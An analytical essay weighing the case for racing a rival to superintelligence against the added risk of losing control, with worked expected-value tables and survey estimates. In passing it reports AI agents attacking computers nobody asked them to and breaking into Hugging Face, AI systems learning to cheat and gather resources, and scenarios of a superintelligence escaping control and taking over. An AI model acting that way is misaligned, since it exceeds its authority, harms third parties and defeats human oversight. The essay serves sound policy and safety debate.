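# The race-to-AGI argument: would a rival's superintelligence be a lesser catastrophe than one's own?

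## What is the argument for racing to AGI, and what does it assume?

The race-to-AGI argument is a case for building very advanced artificial intelligence before a rival does, even though the technology is dangerous. Its premise is that if a cautious country or company pauses, its competitors will carry on, and the least scrupulous of them will build the first superintelligence. Usually the cautious side is the United States and the competitor is China. Politicians, AI executives and security analysts have made the argument, especially since 2024, in disputes over chip exports, safety rules and proposals to slow AI development. Critics answer that a system nobody can control would be just as catastrophic no matter who built it.

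Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI at least as capable as skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human at nearly all of it. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest it might be as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or fieldmice. Definitions of AGI vary. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines it as AI that matches the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, speaks of "powerful AI", which he describes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) as smarter than a Nobel laureate across most fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running in millions of copies. The choice of definition matters little to the argument, which depends on whether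 the AI is strong enough to give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other means large enough to let the owner dominate the world.

An AI system is aligned if it pursues what its developers or users intend. Loss of control occurs when a system acts against its developers' intentions and they can no longer stop it. A perfectly aligned superintelligence could still serve a tyrant, since alignment does not guarantee that the intentions are good.

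### The premises

Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. Developers can build AGI soon.
2. Whoever controls it while competitors do not gains a decisive strategic advantage.
3. A rival's dominance would be terrible.
4. The rival is racing, or will race.
5. Racing removes more danger than it adds.

So one's own side should race.

The first four assumptions are in substance those that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list as typically motivating racing. Proponents often leave the comparison of dangers unstated, but the conclusion does not follow without it. Someone can believe that AGI is near, that it would give its owner control of the world, that China would abuse it and that China is building it as fast as it can, and still oppose racing, because going faster might raise the chance of losing control of AGI by more than it lowers the chance of Chinese domination. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum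 grant the first four assumptions in the first part of their case and still find severe problems with racing.

Racing to AGI makes sense only if AGI is near. Amodei thought in January 2026 that powerful AI might be one or two years away, but that it could take considerably longer. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts that estimated a 50% chance that AI could outperform humans on nearly all tasks by 2047, and add that many people now expect AGI within a decade. Some of the shorter forecasts rely on an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems do AI research that produces better systems, which then do further research faster. Such a loop could also turn a small lead into a very large one.

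That possibility does a lot of work in the fullest statement of the argument, Aschenbrenner's *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), a chapter of the essay series *Situational Awareness* by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. A country with superintelligence, he reasons, could run billions of automated scientists and engineers day and night, and so get through decades of military progress in a few years. To show what a lead of that size is worth he turns to the Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with 20 to 30 years' advantage in technology won a ground war in 100 hours. By his figures the coalition lost 292 dead and Iraq between 20,000 and 50,000. He doubts that nuclear weapons would save the laggard. Better sensors could find its submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones could sabotage its forces, and robot factories could turn out thousands of interceptors for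 every incoming missile. With a fast enough intelligence explosion, a lead of mere months might do. (Rendall and colleagues note that the political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.)

Aschenbrenner argues that a rival's dominance would be so terrible because it might never end. Past dictators depended on soldiers and police who could turn on them, whereas a ruler with obedient robots, and with AI that assesses every citizen for dissent, would not have to fear a coup or revolt. The premise can also rest on a weaker claim. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that a hostile state with a decisive advantage would gravely threaten national security even if it never tried to spread its system abroad.

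Aschenbrenner's claim that China would race to AGI was a forecast. He wrote about what would follow "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party recognized the importance of AGI, and advised Americans to plan for an all-out Chinese effort. He argued that China could outbuild the United States in electricity and data centres, and steal the algorithms from poorly guarded American laboratories. More than two years later, Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

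The argument is strongest if the rival is not only racing but would race whatever one did. If Beijing speeds up because Washington does, American racing helps to create the threat used to justify it. This is one of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's main objections. Amodei, however, writes that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going". He does not see how to persuade them otherwise, given how valuable the technology is and how little anyone could do to enforce a deal.

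Aschenbrenner does argue for the comparison of dangers. He accepts that humans may fail to control superintelligence, and he regards a neck-and-neck contest as the worst possible setting in which to build it, since neither side would dare to slow down. His remedy is a wide lead. A two-month lead would leave the United States no margin for safety, he argues, whereas a two-year lead would let it delay for six months during the intelligence explosion, or shift much of its computing power to alignment research, and still come first. Amodei similarly argues that denying China advanced chips and the machines that make them would give democracies a buffer they can "spend" on building more carefully. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) puts the achievable lead at 12 to 24 months.

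This is a much better argument than "go faster", but it depends on the leader actually using the lead to slow down. The reasons for building a lead (the rival is close, and a few months could decide the outcome) will still be reasons to keep it when the time comes to slow down.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing, but they describe another argument for it. On this argument, alignment researchers need powerful systems to study, because results from weaker ones may not carry over, and powerful systems might do some of the research themselves. Slowing frontier development could therefore slow safety work too, so delay would protect us less than it appears to. They respond that racing carries several dangers besides loss of control. For example, a state that expects its adversary to gain a decisive advantage has a motive for preventive war.

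### Who has made the argument

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* appeared in October 2024, four months after Aschenbrenner's essay. It is mainly about the benefits of AI, but it also describes a strategy he called the "entente". A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, scale up quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to achieve military superiority and share the benefits with countries that supported it, until even its worst adversaries were better off giving up the contest. Amodei hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991". In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), the physicist Max Tegmark quotes the passage and interprets "scaling quickly" as code for racing to build AGI.

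In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Two months later Amodei and Pottinger (2025), the latter a former deputy national security adviser, wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that the incoming Trump administration had a chance to establish a historic American advantage. The day after attending the inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the new president that America must win "the AI War", as Transformer reported in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The administration put "Winning the Race" in the title of its July 2025 AI Action Plan, which called it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win, in a passage quoted by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum.

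In September 2026, Donald Trump gave his own version of the argument, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" He was responding to Amodei, who had just called for the industry to slow its capability gains, though not so far as to let China overtake. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei still held that abstaining could place AI "in the hands of authoritarian powers", but also that building it too fast was reckless. Trump's slogan assumes that the winner gains a decisive advantage and omits the danger of building too fast. According to Mint's *‘Trump, Xi Too Consumed To Save The World From AI’*, he called the safety warnings a "sick conspiracy". Someone who believes that can support racing without comparing dangers, because they think racing adds none. Aschenbrenner and Amodei make the harder case, which admits the danger and still recommends staying ahead.

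Popular versions of the argument are also unclear about what counts as winning. Leavy (2026), who sides with Trump in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, says a country can win by reaching superintelligence first or by creating the open-weight model (one that anyone may download and modify) on which everyone else builds. But the case for taking grave risks to come first depends on defeat being irreversible, and a country that loses the market for open-weight models can try to win it back.

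The same difficulty arises in Anthropic's May 2026 paper. Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has conclusively won, whereas Anthropic expects an ongoing contest for advantage. But a decisive strategic advantage is a finish line, more or less by definition. If no lead ever becomes conclusive, falling behind is harmful and perhaps dangerous, but a country can recover from it.

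One can also accept only part of the argument. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply halt while China continues, and wants democracies to stay strong enough to deter aggression. But he calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated", and asks which capabilities China would have to lead in, by how much and for how long. Racing means letting the aim of being first govern one's AI development, with some loss of caution. This is a stronger position than refusing to stop alone, so evidence against stopping alone does not establish the case for racing.

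### Whose argument is it?

None of the five premises names a country, so a Chinese official could make the same argument with the United States as the rival. The official would have better evidence that the rival means to race than an American has about China: a congressional commission asking for a Manhattan Project, an Action Plan about winning, and a president who says so emphatically. Even a proposal for restraint can look hostile to China. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's slowdown plan as an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony", in a passage Alberto quotes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

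Aschenbrenner partly acknowledges the symmetry, since he expects the leaps in capability that spur Washington to act to spur Beijing too. Tegmark goes further, arguing that an American entente strategy "virtually guarantees" a Chinese race. International relations scholars call this pattern the security dilemma. One state arms for defence, its neighbour sees preparations for attack and arms in turn, and both end up less safe. The *Current Affairs* essay *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* objects that Amodei never discusses it.

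Companies can also make this argument about one another. Amodei writes that if one company does not build powerful AI, others will do so nearly as fast. On the forum LessWrong, Tegmark describes a camp of AI safety advocates who consider superintelligence inevitable and conclude that their own in-group, such as their company, had better build it. The US government worries mostly about what China would do with a system under its control, whereas a safety-minded laboratory worries that a less careful competitor will lose control of the system it builds. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei explains why the builder's identity could still matter when the danger is loss of control. That danger, he argues, depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. This seems right, but every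 laboratory can consider itself the careful one, and if several act on that belief, they will race one another.

"We should race" can mean either that racing serves the nation's interest or that it is best for the world, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out. Any state that fears foreign domination can use the self-interested version, so Washington and Beijing could both accept it without contradicting each other. The moral version requires that the world be much better off if one particular side wins, and Washington and Beijing cannot both be right that theirs is that side. An American who relies on it has to argue that liberal democracies would be substantially less likely to abuse unlimited power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum criticize the self-interested version because it assumes less, and they think the same objections defeat the moral one.

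American proponents move between the two. Aschenbrenner calls superintelligence a matter of national security that the United States must win. He also says that he does not know what the right values are and that he trusts free societies to find and correct their mistakes, a reason that a Brazilian or an Indian could share. Amodei appeals to democracy throughout, but warns that the AI tools democracies need against autocracies could create tyranny at home if taken too far.

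Which version one holds affects how much risk one should accept. A government that counts only its own citizens may see both conquest by a rival and death from a runaway AI as close to total loss, so risking the second to avoid the first can seem reasonable. Someone who counts everybody has to consider that most of humanity would survive the conquest.

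## If superintelligence could kill everyone, why would it matter who builds it first?

The case for racing depends on the winner being able to use superintelligence to dominate the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Someone can't be certain both that any superintelligence would kill its makers and that its makers would rule the world, because a builder can rule through a superintelligence only while it does what the builder wants.

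The debate's slogans don't address whether a superintelligence would obey its builder. Max Tegmark responded to the 2024 proposal for an AGI Manhattan Project with "An AGI race is a suicide race", which Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026) cites alongside Trump's claim that whoever wins AI wins. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance", in an essay that Transformer quotes. There is nothing to win if Tegmark is literally right. Andreessen's claim holds only if AI will probably obey whoever builds it, since otherwise extinction would be the greater risk.

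In an interview for Exame's *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'* (2026), Soares says that developers train AI systems on hundreds of millions of hard problems, and that the systems pick up whatever behaviour helps to solve them, including gathering resources and cheating. He argues that an AI far more capable than humans could wipe us out just by competing with us for the same resources, even if it did not hate us. This argument applies equally to developers in California and Hangzhou.

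Two questions therefore matter: who builds the first superintelligence, and whether the builder keeps control of it.

| | The builder keeps control | The builder loses control |
|---|---|---|
| **Own side builds first** | Own side can dominate the world, and may use that power well or badly | The AI may kill or dominate everyone, own side included |
| **Rival builds first** | The rival can dominate the world, and may use that power well or badly | The AI may kill or dominate everyone, the rival included |

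Supporters of racing worry mostly about the left-hand column, where it matters a great deal who wins. In the right-hand column, the outcome is the same whoever wins. Rendall and colleagues describe the difference in terms from international relations. States now exist in anarchy, with no authority above them, and a state with a decisive advantage could put itself at the top of a hierarchy. But a superintelligence that escaped human control "might itself become the hierarch".

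Nobody has shown that either column is impossible. A review in Lawfare calls the central thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would overthrow humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. Soares does not claim certainty either. In *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, he says everyone's death is "the most likely outcome" if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI with anything like current techniques. He told Exame to read the book's title as one would read "if our bus goes over that cliff, we will die", a warning someone could give even though a tree on the cliff face might catch the bus.

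Superintelligence could kill everyone and it could still matter who builds it first, because both claims are about probabilities. Suppose a superintelligence has a 30% chance of escaping its builder's control, whoever the builder is. Then there is a 70% chance that the builder's identity will matter. If the chance of escape is 99%, there is only a 1% chance that it will matter. And if Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, is right that there is "zero chance" of AI ending humanity, who builds it first is nearly the only question left.

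A government might also control its first superintelligence, dominate the world for some years and then lose control of a later system. Rendall and colleagues warn that an aligned AI may not stay aligned, particularly if it has to compete with powerful misaligned ones.

### Why not race anyway?

A common reply is that we should race even if all of this is true. If AI kills everyone, it makes no difference which country built it, but if it doesn't, the first country to build it will probably run the world. Racing is therefore no worse in the first case and much better in the second, so we should race however likely the catastrophe is.

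This looks like an application of the sure-thing principle, which the statistician Leonard Savage set out in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Savage imagined a businessman considering buying a property just before a presidential election. The businessman realizes he would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win, so he buys without waiting for the result. His reasoning is sound because his purchase will not affect who wins.

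Racing, however, might affect whether we survive. Ignoring this is the same mistake that the philosopher Michael Dummett described in a civilian during the bombing of London. The civilian reasons that if a bomb is going to kill him, precautions are useless, and if it isn't, he doesn't need them. So he stays out of the shelter, even though going in would lower his chance of dying.

Believing that catastrophe is already likely is a bad reason to be relaxed about extra risk. Suppose a cautious approach leaves a 90% chance of catastrophe and racing raises it to 95%. The chance of survival falls from 10% to 5%, so racing eliminates half of the futures in which it would matter who won. The same five-point increase does proportionally less damage when the risk starts low. Going from 5% to 10% reduces the chance of survival from 95% to 90%, a loss of about one-nineteenth.

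Racing could still be the better choice at a 95% risk of extinction. Someone who thought a rival's victory nearly as bad as extinction would accept half the chance of survival if their own side were certain to win whenever humanity survived. But they would have to weigh extinction against a rival's victory, which the rejoinder was supposed to make unnecessary.

Few people in this debate assume that the chance of catastrophe is the same whatever one's side does. It could be the same if alignment were so easy that even hurried developers managed it, or so hard that careful ones failed too. But Amodei believes that an extra year or two of alignment work, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to shorten the time for such work and draw money away from it. *Are we Doomed to an AI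 Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two competing states mathematically. It gives racing a 15% risk of catastrophe, based loosely on surveys of AI researchers, and treats a pause as safe. The size of the difference is debatable, but if racing adds any risk, the argument for building superintelligence first is incomplete unless it accounts for that risk.

### Does it follow that nobody should build it?

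If an uncontrollable superintelligence would certainly kill everyone whether the United States or China built it, it does not matter which country builds it first. Opponents of racing can mistakenly conclude from this that their own country should hold back. To justify that, they would also have to show that restraint makes it less likely that anyone builds a superintelligence.

If superintelligence is certain to be fatal and China is certain to build it, American restraint would only delay everyone's death, perhaps by a few years. Those years would be worth having, and people might use them to find a way out, but this is a much weaker case for restraint than opponents of the race usually have in mind. Suppose instead that American restraint would reduce the chance of anyone building it from 100% to 60%, because China was racing only in response or agreed to stop as well. Restraint would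 then give humanity a 40% chance of survival that it would not otherwise have. The strength of the case for restraint therefore depends on how it would affect China's decision to build, which we cannot infer from how deadly the technology is.

Soares avoids this mistake. He wants the United States and China to treat advanced AI chips like fissile material, recording where they are and submitting them to international monitoring. He told Exame that an agreement between those two countries would be enough to stop any company or third country from reaching superintelligence alone. A podcast by Bateman and Soares (2025) also presents his remedy as joint action by the United States, China and others. His remark about the bus is less careful. He says common sense tells you to stop the bus before you debate the exact odds, which is good advice if one driver controls the brake. But supporters of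 racing think a rival would keep going even if their own side stopped.

Another version of the mistake is to confuse equal danger with certain danger. If American and Chinese systems each had a 30% chance of escaping control, it would still matter who built the first one, because 70% of the time the builder would stay in charge. When the risks are equal, one should be indifferent about who builds first only if control is certain to fail or the rival would use its power no worse than one's own side would. Most people who say that it makes no difference who wins do not believe either.

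### What does "existential" mean?

Some of the confusion comes from the word "existential", which covers more than extinction. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom applied it to any risk that could end Earth-originating intelligent life early or permanently and drastically damage its prospects of developing well. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, such as by extinction or a dystopia from which humanity could never recover.

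By Bostrom's or Ord's definition, a worldwide tyranny that never ended would be an existential catastrophe, even if billions of people lived under it. So someone who calls a Chinese victory an existential catastrophe may be using the term correctly. But if the Communist Party took over the world and its successors liberalized eighty years later, the takeover would have been a disaster but not an existential catastrophe. This is why Aschenbrenner's claim that AI could make a dictatorship last forever is so important to his argument. The definitions would also cover a permanent American tyranny, and an AI that took power from humans and kept them alive.

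Extinction and permanent tyranny can both be called catastrophes, but they need not be equally bad. Extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent any later generation from existing. A permanent tyranny might leave most people alive, with families, friendships and some pleasures, though how bad it would be depends on the tyranny.

Security analysts often use "existential" more narrowly, for threats to the survival of a state. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) consider a government that treats such a threat as equivalent to the end of humanity. They use defensive realism, a theory on which states put their own survival first. For such a state, being at the complete mercy of an adversary and human extinction are both worst-case outcomes. The political scientist Nathan Sears had observed that whatever threatens humanity threatens every state, because no nation can outlive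 humanity. Katzke and Futerman agree, but note that a state might still risk extinction to avoid a more probable defeat.

In their example, the United States is close to building superintelligence and sees a 10% chance that it will lose control and endanger human survival. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which would end either in loss of control or in Chinese dominance. The United States considers these outcomes equally bad, so it builds, accepting a 10% chance of total defeat rather than a 20% chance.

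Suppose we count only extinction. The example doesn't include a probability that China would lose control, so assume it is also 10% and that losing control means extinction. If the United States holds back, the chance of extinction is 10% of 20%, or 2%. If it builds, the chance is 10%. Building therefore makes extinction five times as likely in order to remove an 18% chance of Chinese dominance. It would reduce the chance of extinction only if China were more than 50% likely to lose control of what it built.

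People have disagreed about this kind of trade before. When physicists on the Manhattan Project considered whether the first atomic test might destroy the atmosphere, Arthur Compton thought it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity, as Katzke and Futerman recall. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" expressed the opposite preference. Two months after Alexandr Wang bought his newspaper advertisement about winning the AI War, he, Dan Hendrycks and Eric Schmidt warned in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that similar thinking could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was to fall behind. The passage, which Rendall and colleagues quote, compares several powers taking that gamble to "global Russian roulette".

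Roussel and colleagues model losing the race to a rival and losing control of a superintelligence as separate losses. Winning safely has a value of 1. If the rival wins and keeps control, the losing state gets less the bigger the winner's advantage is, and nothing in a winner-takes-all contest. The harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence has no upper limit, and both states suffer it. They argue that otherwise the model would treat loss of control as, at worst, equivalent to subordination to the other side. This seems the right way to set up the problem. A government can still decide that it would find the two equally bad, but it has to say so, because calling both existential doesn't show that they are equally bad.

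### The trap in the argument for racing

Katzke and Futerman also make an argument, which they call an internal critique, that does not require anyone to change their values. They grant the assumptions that make people want to race and ask what else would be true if those assumptions were correct.

If superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive advantage over all others, including those with nuclear weapons, then it could overpower the armed forces of China or Russia. Such a system could also overpower the armed forces of the United States. Unlike an atomic bomb, which does not choose its own targets, a superintelligence would owe much of its military value to its ability to act autonomously. A more decisive weapon would therefore put its builder in more danger if the builder lost control of it.

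Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumption also makes loss of control more likely. To dominate the world, the winner would need AI far stronger than that of rivals who also had advanced AI. Those rivals could keep up if AI improved gradually, so a decisive advantage probably requires a sudden leap in capability, for example because AI systems had begun to automate AI research. But control is also hardest during a sudden leap. Methods that work on today's systems might fail on ones that are orders of magnitude more capable, and developers would have very little time to invent new methods, especially if a race had already drawn their resources away from safety.

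Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* makes a similar point about gradual progress. Suppose AI makes the economy double every four years, which is faster than any country has ever managed. A country two years ahead of its rival would then be about 40% richer. That is a big advantage, but Russia's economy is ten times the size of Ukraine's and this has not guaranteed it victory. Nobody now thinks that the winner of the "electricity race" ended up ruling the world. Coming second is tolerable if AI is like electricity, and an AI powerful enough to make coming second intolerable would also be very dangerous to the country that comes first.

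A country might instead gain a decisive advantage slowly, through a small lead that compounds year after year, which would give it more time to learn how to control its systems. Katzke and Futerman think this unlikely because the losing states would see what was coming and could steal the technology or attack the project long before it was finished, and because gradual advances tend to spread across borders. Both points are reasonable but not conclusive. A state can see defeat coming and be unable to prevent it, and American export controls exist largely to stop advances from spreading.

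A bigger weakness of the critique is that Katzke and Futerman say they take no position on how likely loss of control is, yet conclude that the assumption behind racing implies a high probability of it. Their argument supports only the claim that the probability is higher than it would be if AI progressed slowly. If a slow transition carried a 1% risk and a sudden leap 5%, everything they say about leaps could be true and a supporter of racing might still think the risk worth taking.

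Katzke and Futerman argue that racing risks a Chinese attack as well as loss of control. If a US project threatened to cancel out China's nuclear deterrent, China would have a reason to attack it before it was finished. Katzke and Futerman see three ways the United States might avoid this, none of them attractive. China might not have noticed what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing and the United States would have no one to beat. The United States might keep its project secret, but that would be hard because the work needs huge data centres and a great deal of electricity. Or China might hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be too close for either side to spare time for safety.

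If the United States succeeded, the company, project leader or security officials in charge of the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans that the country had over foreigners, and would be well placed to carry out a coup. The top left cell of the table may therefore be less attractive than it looks to someone racing to protect liberal democracy. Katzke and Futerman infer from these dangers that each state would prefer to hold back if it trusted the other to do the same.

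### What if the risk is moderate?

The best reply is that the danger of losing control may be real but not overwhelming. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* cites a survey of thousands of AI researchers in which the median respondent put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5% to 10%, depending on the question's wording. The average was between 15% and 20%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, estimates a 10–20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Soares himself says that a weaker version of his view, "at least a 10% chance of human extinction" if we rush, has become mainstream among AI researchers.

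Someone who sees a 15% chance of losing control of superintelligence has good reason to be frightened. They also see an 85% chance that the builder stays in charge, so they have good reason to care who the builder is. These concerns are compatible, so Wang, now chief AI officer at Meta, could have been right both when he wanted America to win the AI War and when he later warned, in 2026, that humanity might lose control of superintelligence.

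Moderate estimates of the risk help the argument for racing. The winner's identity is more likely to matter, and a given increase in risk removes a smaller share of our chance of survival. Someone who puts the risk at 10% can therefore favour racing on grounds that would be reckless at 90%. But they need to know how much racing adds to the 10%, and the survey didn't measure that. Respondents gave one figure for the danger from AI, without distinguishing careful projects from hurried ones. The question also covered outcomes as bad as extinction, so some respondents may have included catastrophes that people survive.

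Treating these figures as measurements would also be a mistake. Rendall and colleagues report that Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence on power-seeking AI in 2023, found it hard to be very confident either that such AI posed a large existential risk or that it posed none. Her finding is enough to make both fears reasonable, but it does not show which should prevail.

### Does Amodei contradict himself?

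Amodei's September 2026 essay contains both fears, and some critics think they do not fit together. Bauschard finds a "deeper contradiction" in it. He says Amodei warns that AI could escape human control, but assumes when discussing China that the same systems will be obedient tools of an ordinary state. Bauschard also asks why we should expect the United States to remain in control of AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength. Katzke and Futerman ask supporters of racing in general much the same question.

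The charge of contradiction is too strong, because Amodei considers both the case where China loses control of its AI and the case where it doesn't. In the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would run alignment risks, and that "even if they avoid those risks" they could dominate democracies militarily.

He is less even-handed about his own side. In the same passage he says American companies are "carefully preventing" the alignment risks. But elsewhere in the essay he describes a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacking computers that nobody had asked them to attack, and says similar but less serious incidents have occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. If American companies are preventing these risks carefully, it is hard to see why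 he thinks they must slow down.

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points to a different tension in Amodei's essay, which asks the United States to slow down and to widen its lead over China at the same time. These goals are logically compatible, because a country can slow down and still widen its lead if export controls slow its rival more. The newspaper's practical objection is stronger. It describes the essay as a plan for a world in which the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to overtake, one of the situations in the model by Roussel and colleagues. According to the newspaper, the sprint ends in that model when the laggard comes to see catastrophe as worse. Amodei writes three paragraphs about chips and one sentence about sharing information on AI incidents with Beijing. If he wants Chinese leaders to fear losing control as much as he does, he might have given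 more space to showing them why they should.

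## How much worse must a rival's victory be to justify a greater risk of catastrophe?

If the United States can't both slow down and stay ahead of China, it will have to decide how much extra risk of losing control of AI to accept for a better chance of coming first. The answer depends on how bad a rival's victory would be.

Put extinction at 0 and a superintelligence that one's own side controls at 1. On this scale, let v be the value of a superintelligence that the rival controls. Someone who sets v at 0.5 thinks a rival's victory would be half as bad as extinction. We also need three probabilities: w, the chance that one's own side builds superintelligence first; d1, the chance of catastrophe if it does; and d2, the chance of catastrophe if the rival does. If catastrophe means extinction, the expected value of a policy is

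w(1 − d1) + (1 − w)(1 − d2)v

The first term is the chance that one's own side comes first and keeps control. The second is the chance that the rival comes first and keeps control, multiplied by the value of that outcome. Catastrophes have a value of 0, so they add nothing.

### A worked example

The numbers here are illustrations, not estimates. Suppose racing gives one's own side an 80% chance of coming first, with a 30% chance of catastrophe if it does and a 40% chance if the rival does. Pausing halves the chance of coming first, to 40%, but it lowers the two chances of catastrophe to 10% and 30%. (The rival's risk falls too, because a rival under less pressure might take more care.) Each policy then leads to one of three outcomes:

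| | Own side in control | Rival in control | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Racing** | 56% | 12% | 32% |
| **Pausing** | 36% | 42% | 22% |

If v is 0.5, racing scores 0.62 and pausing 0.57. Racing is slightly better, even though it makes extinction nearly half as likely again.

The policies tie when 0.56 + 0.12v equals 0.36 + 0.42v, which happens at v = 0.67. Racing is the better policy if v is lower, and pausing is better if v is higher. Equivalently, racing adds 10 points to the chance of catastrophe and takes 30 points off the chance of living under a rival's superintelligence, so it is worthwhile only if a rival's victory would be more than 10/30, or a third, as bad as extinction. In general, this threshold is the increase in the chance of catastrophe divided by the decrease in the chance of a rival's victory. If it is more than one, only someone who considers a rival's victory worse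 than extinction has a reason to race.

The verdict is easy to change, as the next table shows. Each row changes only what it lists, and v is 0.5 unless a row gives another value.

| Change to the example | Racing | Pausing | Racing is better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62 | 0.57 | v is below 0.67 |
| A rival's victory would be fairly mild (v = 0.8) | 0.66 | 0.70 | v is below 0.67 |
| A rival's victory would be worse than extinction (v = −0.5) | 0.50 | 0.15 | v is below 0.67 |
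| Racing raises one's own risk to 50% | 0.46 | 0.57 | v is below 0.13 |
| Pausing leaves a 60% chance of coming first | 0.62 | 0.68 | v is below 0.13 |
| Every risk is 20%, whatever anyone does | 0.72 | 0.56 | v is below 1 |
| Catastrophe is certain, whatever anyone does | 0 | 0 | never |

Between the fourth and fifth rows, a change of 20 percentage points in one probability moves the break-even from 0.67 to 0.13. So two people could agree on how bad Chinese domination would be and still disagree about racing, because one thinks a pause would shrink the lead less than the other expects.

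If v is negative, meaning that a rival's victory is worse than extinction, then it is better for the rival to lose control of its superintelligence than to keep it. An American who believes v is −0.5 should hope that a Chinese superintelligence would kill everyone rather than obey the Chinese government. They should also be sorry to see Chinese laboratories get better at alignment. Some people may accept this, but I doubt that most of those who call tyranny a fate worse than death have considered it.

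### What if both sides hold off?

The example assumes that somebody always builds superintelligence, but a pause might lead the rival to stop too. Let h be the chance that pausing leads both sides to hold off, and suppose that this outcome is worth 0.9, a little less than a victory because the benefits of superintelligence come later. At v = 0.5, pausing now scores 0.9h + 0.57(1 − h), which is higher than the score for racing once h exceeds about 15%.

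Even someone who thinks a rival's victory is exactly as bad as extinction should pause if h is above 37%. Supporters of racing therefore need to show more than how terrible the rival is. They also need to show that it is unlikely to reciprocate, as Amodei tries to do when he says that authoritarian countries would keep going. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that racing may be warranted if one's opponent is certain to race. They concede slightly too much, since h is zero in the original example and pausing is still better for anyone who puts v above 0.67.

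The government in Katzke and Futerman's example, which prefers a 10% risk of losing control to a 20% chance that China builds superintelligence, sets v, the value of a rival's victory, at zero. Assume again that China would also have a 10% chance of losing control, and that a world without superintelligence would be worth 1. Then the United States should build only if v is below 0.56. If a world without superintelligence is worth only 0.9, the United States should build unless a Chinese victory would be as good as its own. So the value of nobody building can matter as much as the value of a rival's victory, though it gets far less attention in the debate.

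Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also give a table of payoffs, in which the supporter of racing assigns 4 to racing alone, 3 to mutual restraint, 2 to a mutual race and 0 to holding back alone. They warn readers to rely only on the order of these numbers. The order is enough to show why each side might be tempted to race, but to judge whether a given increase in the risk of extinction is worth accepting, we need to know how much better one outcome is than another.

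### How likely is catastrophe?

The best-known estimates come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. In December 2024 it invited people who had published at six leading AI venues to take its latest survey, and it published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, received replies from about a tenth and analysed 1,580 of them. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) quotes the main question, which asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%.

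The mean is higher because a minority gave very high figures. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more. According to its *FAQ*, AI Impacts assigned the versions at random to check whether the wording affected the answers, and one version asked only about the next hundred years. In 2023 the wording made little difference. The mix of respondents might matter more, since AI Impacts thinks the survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at these venues. The answers also came long before the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

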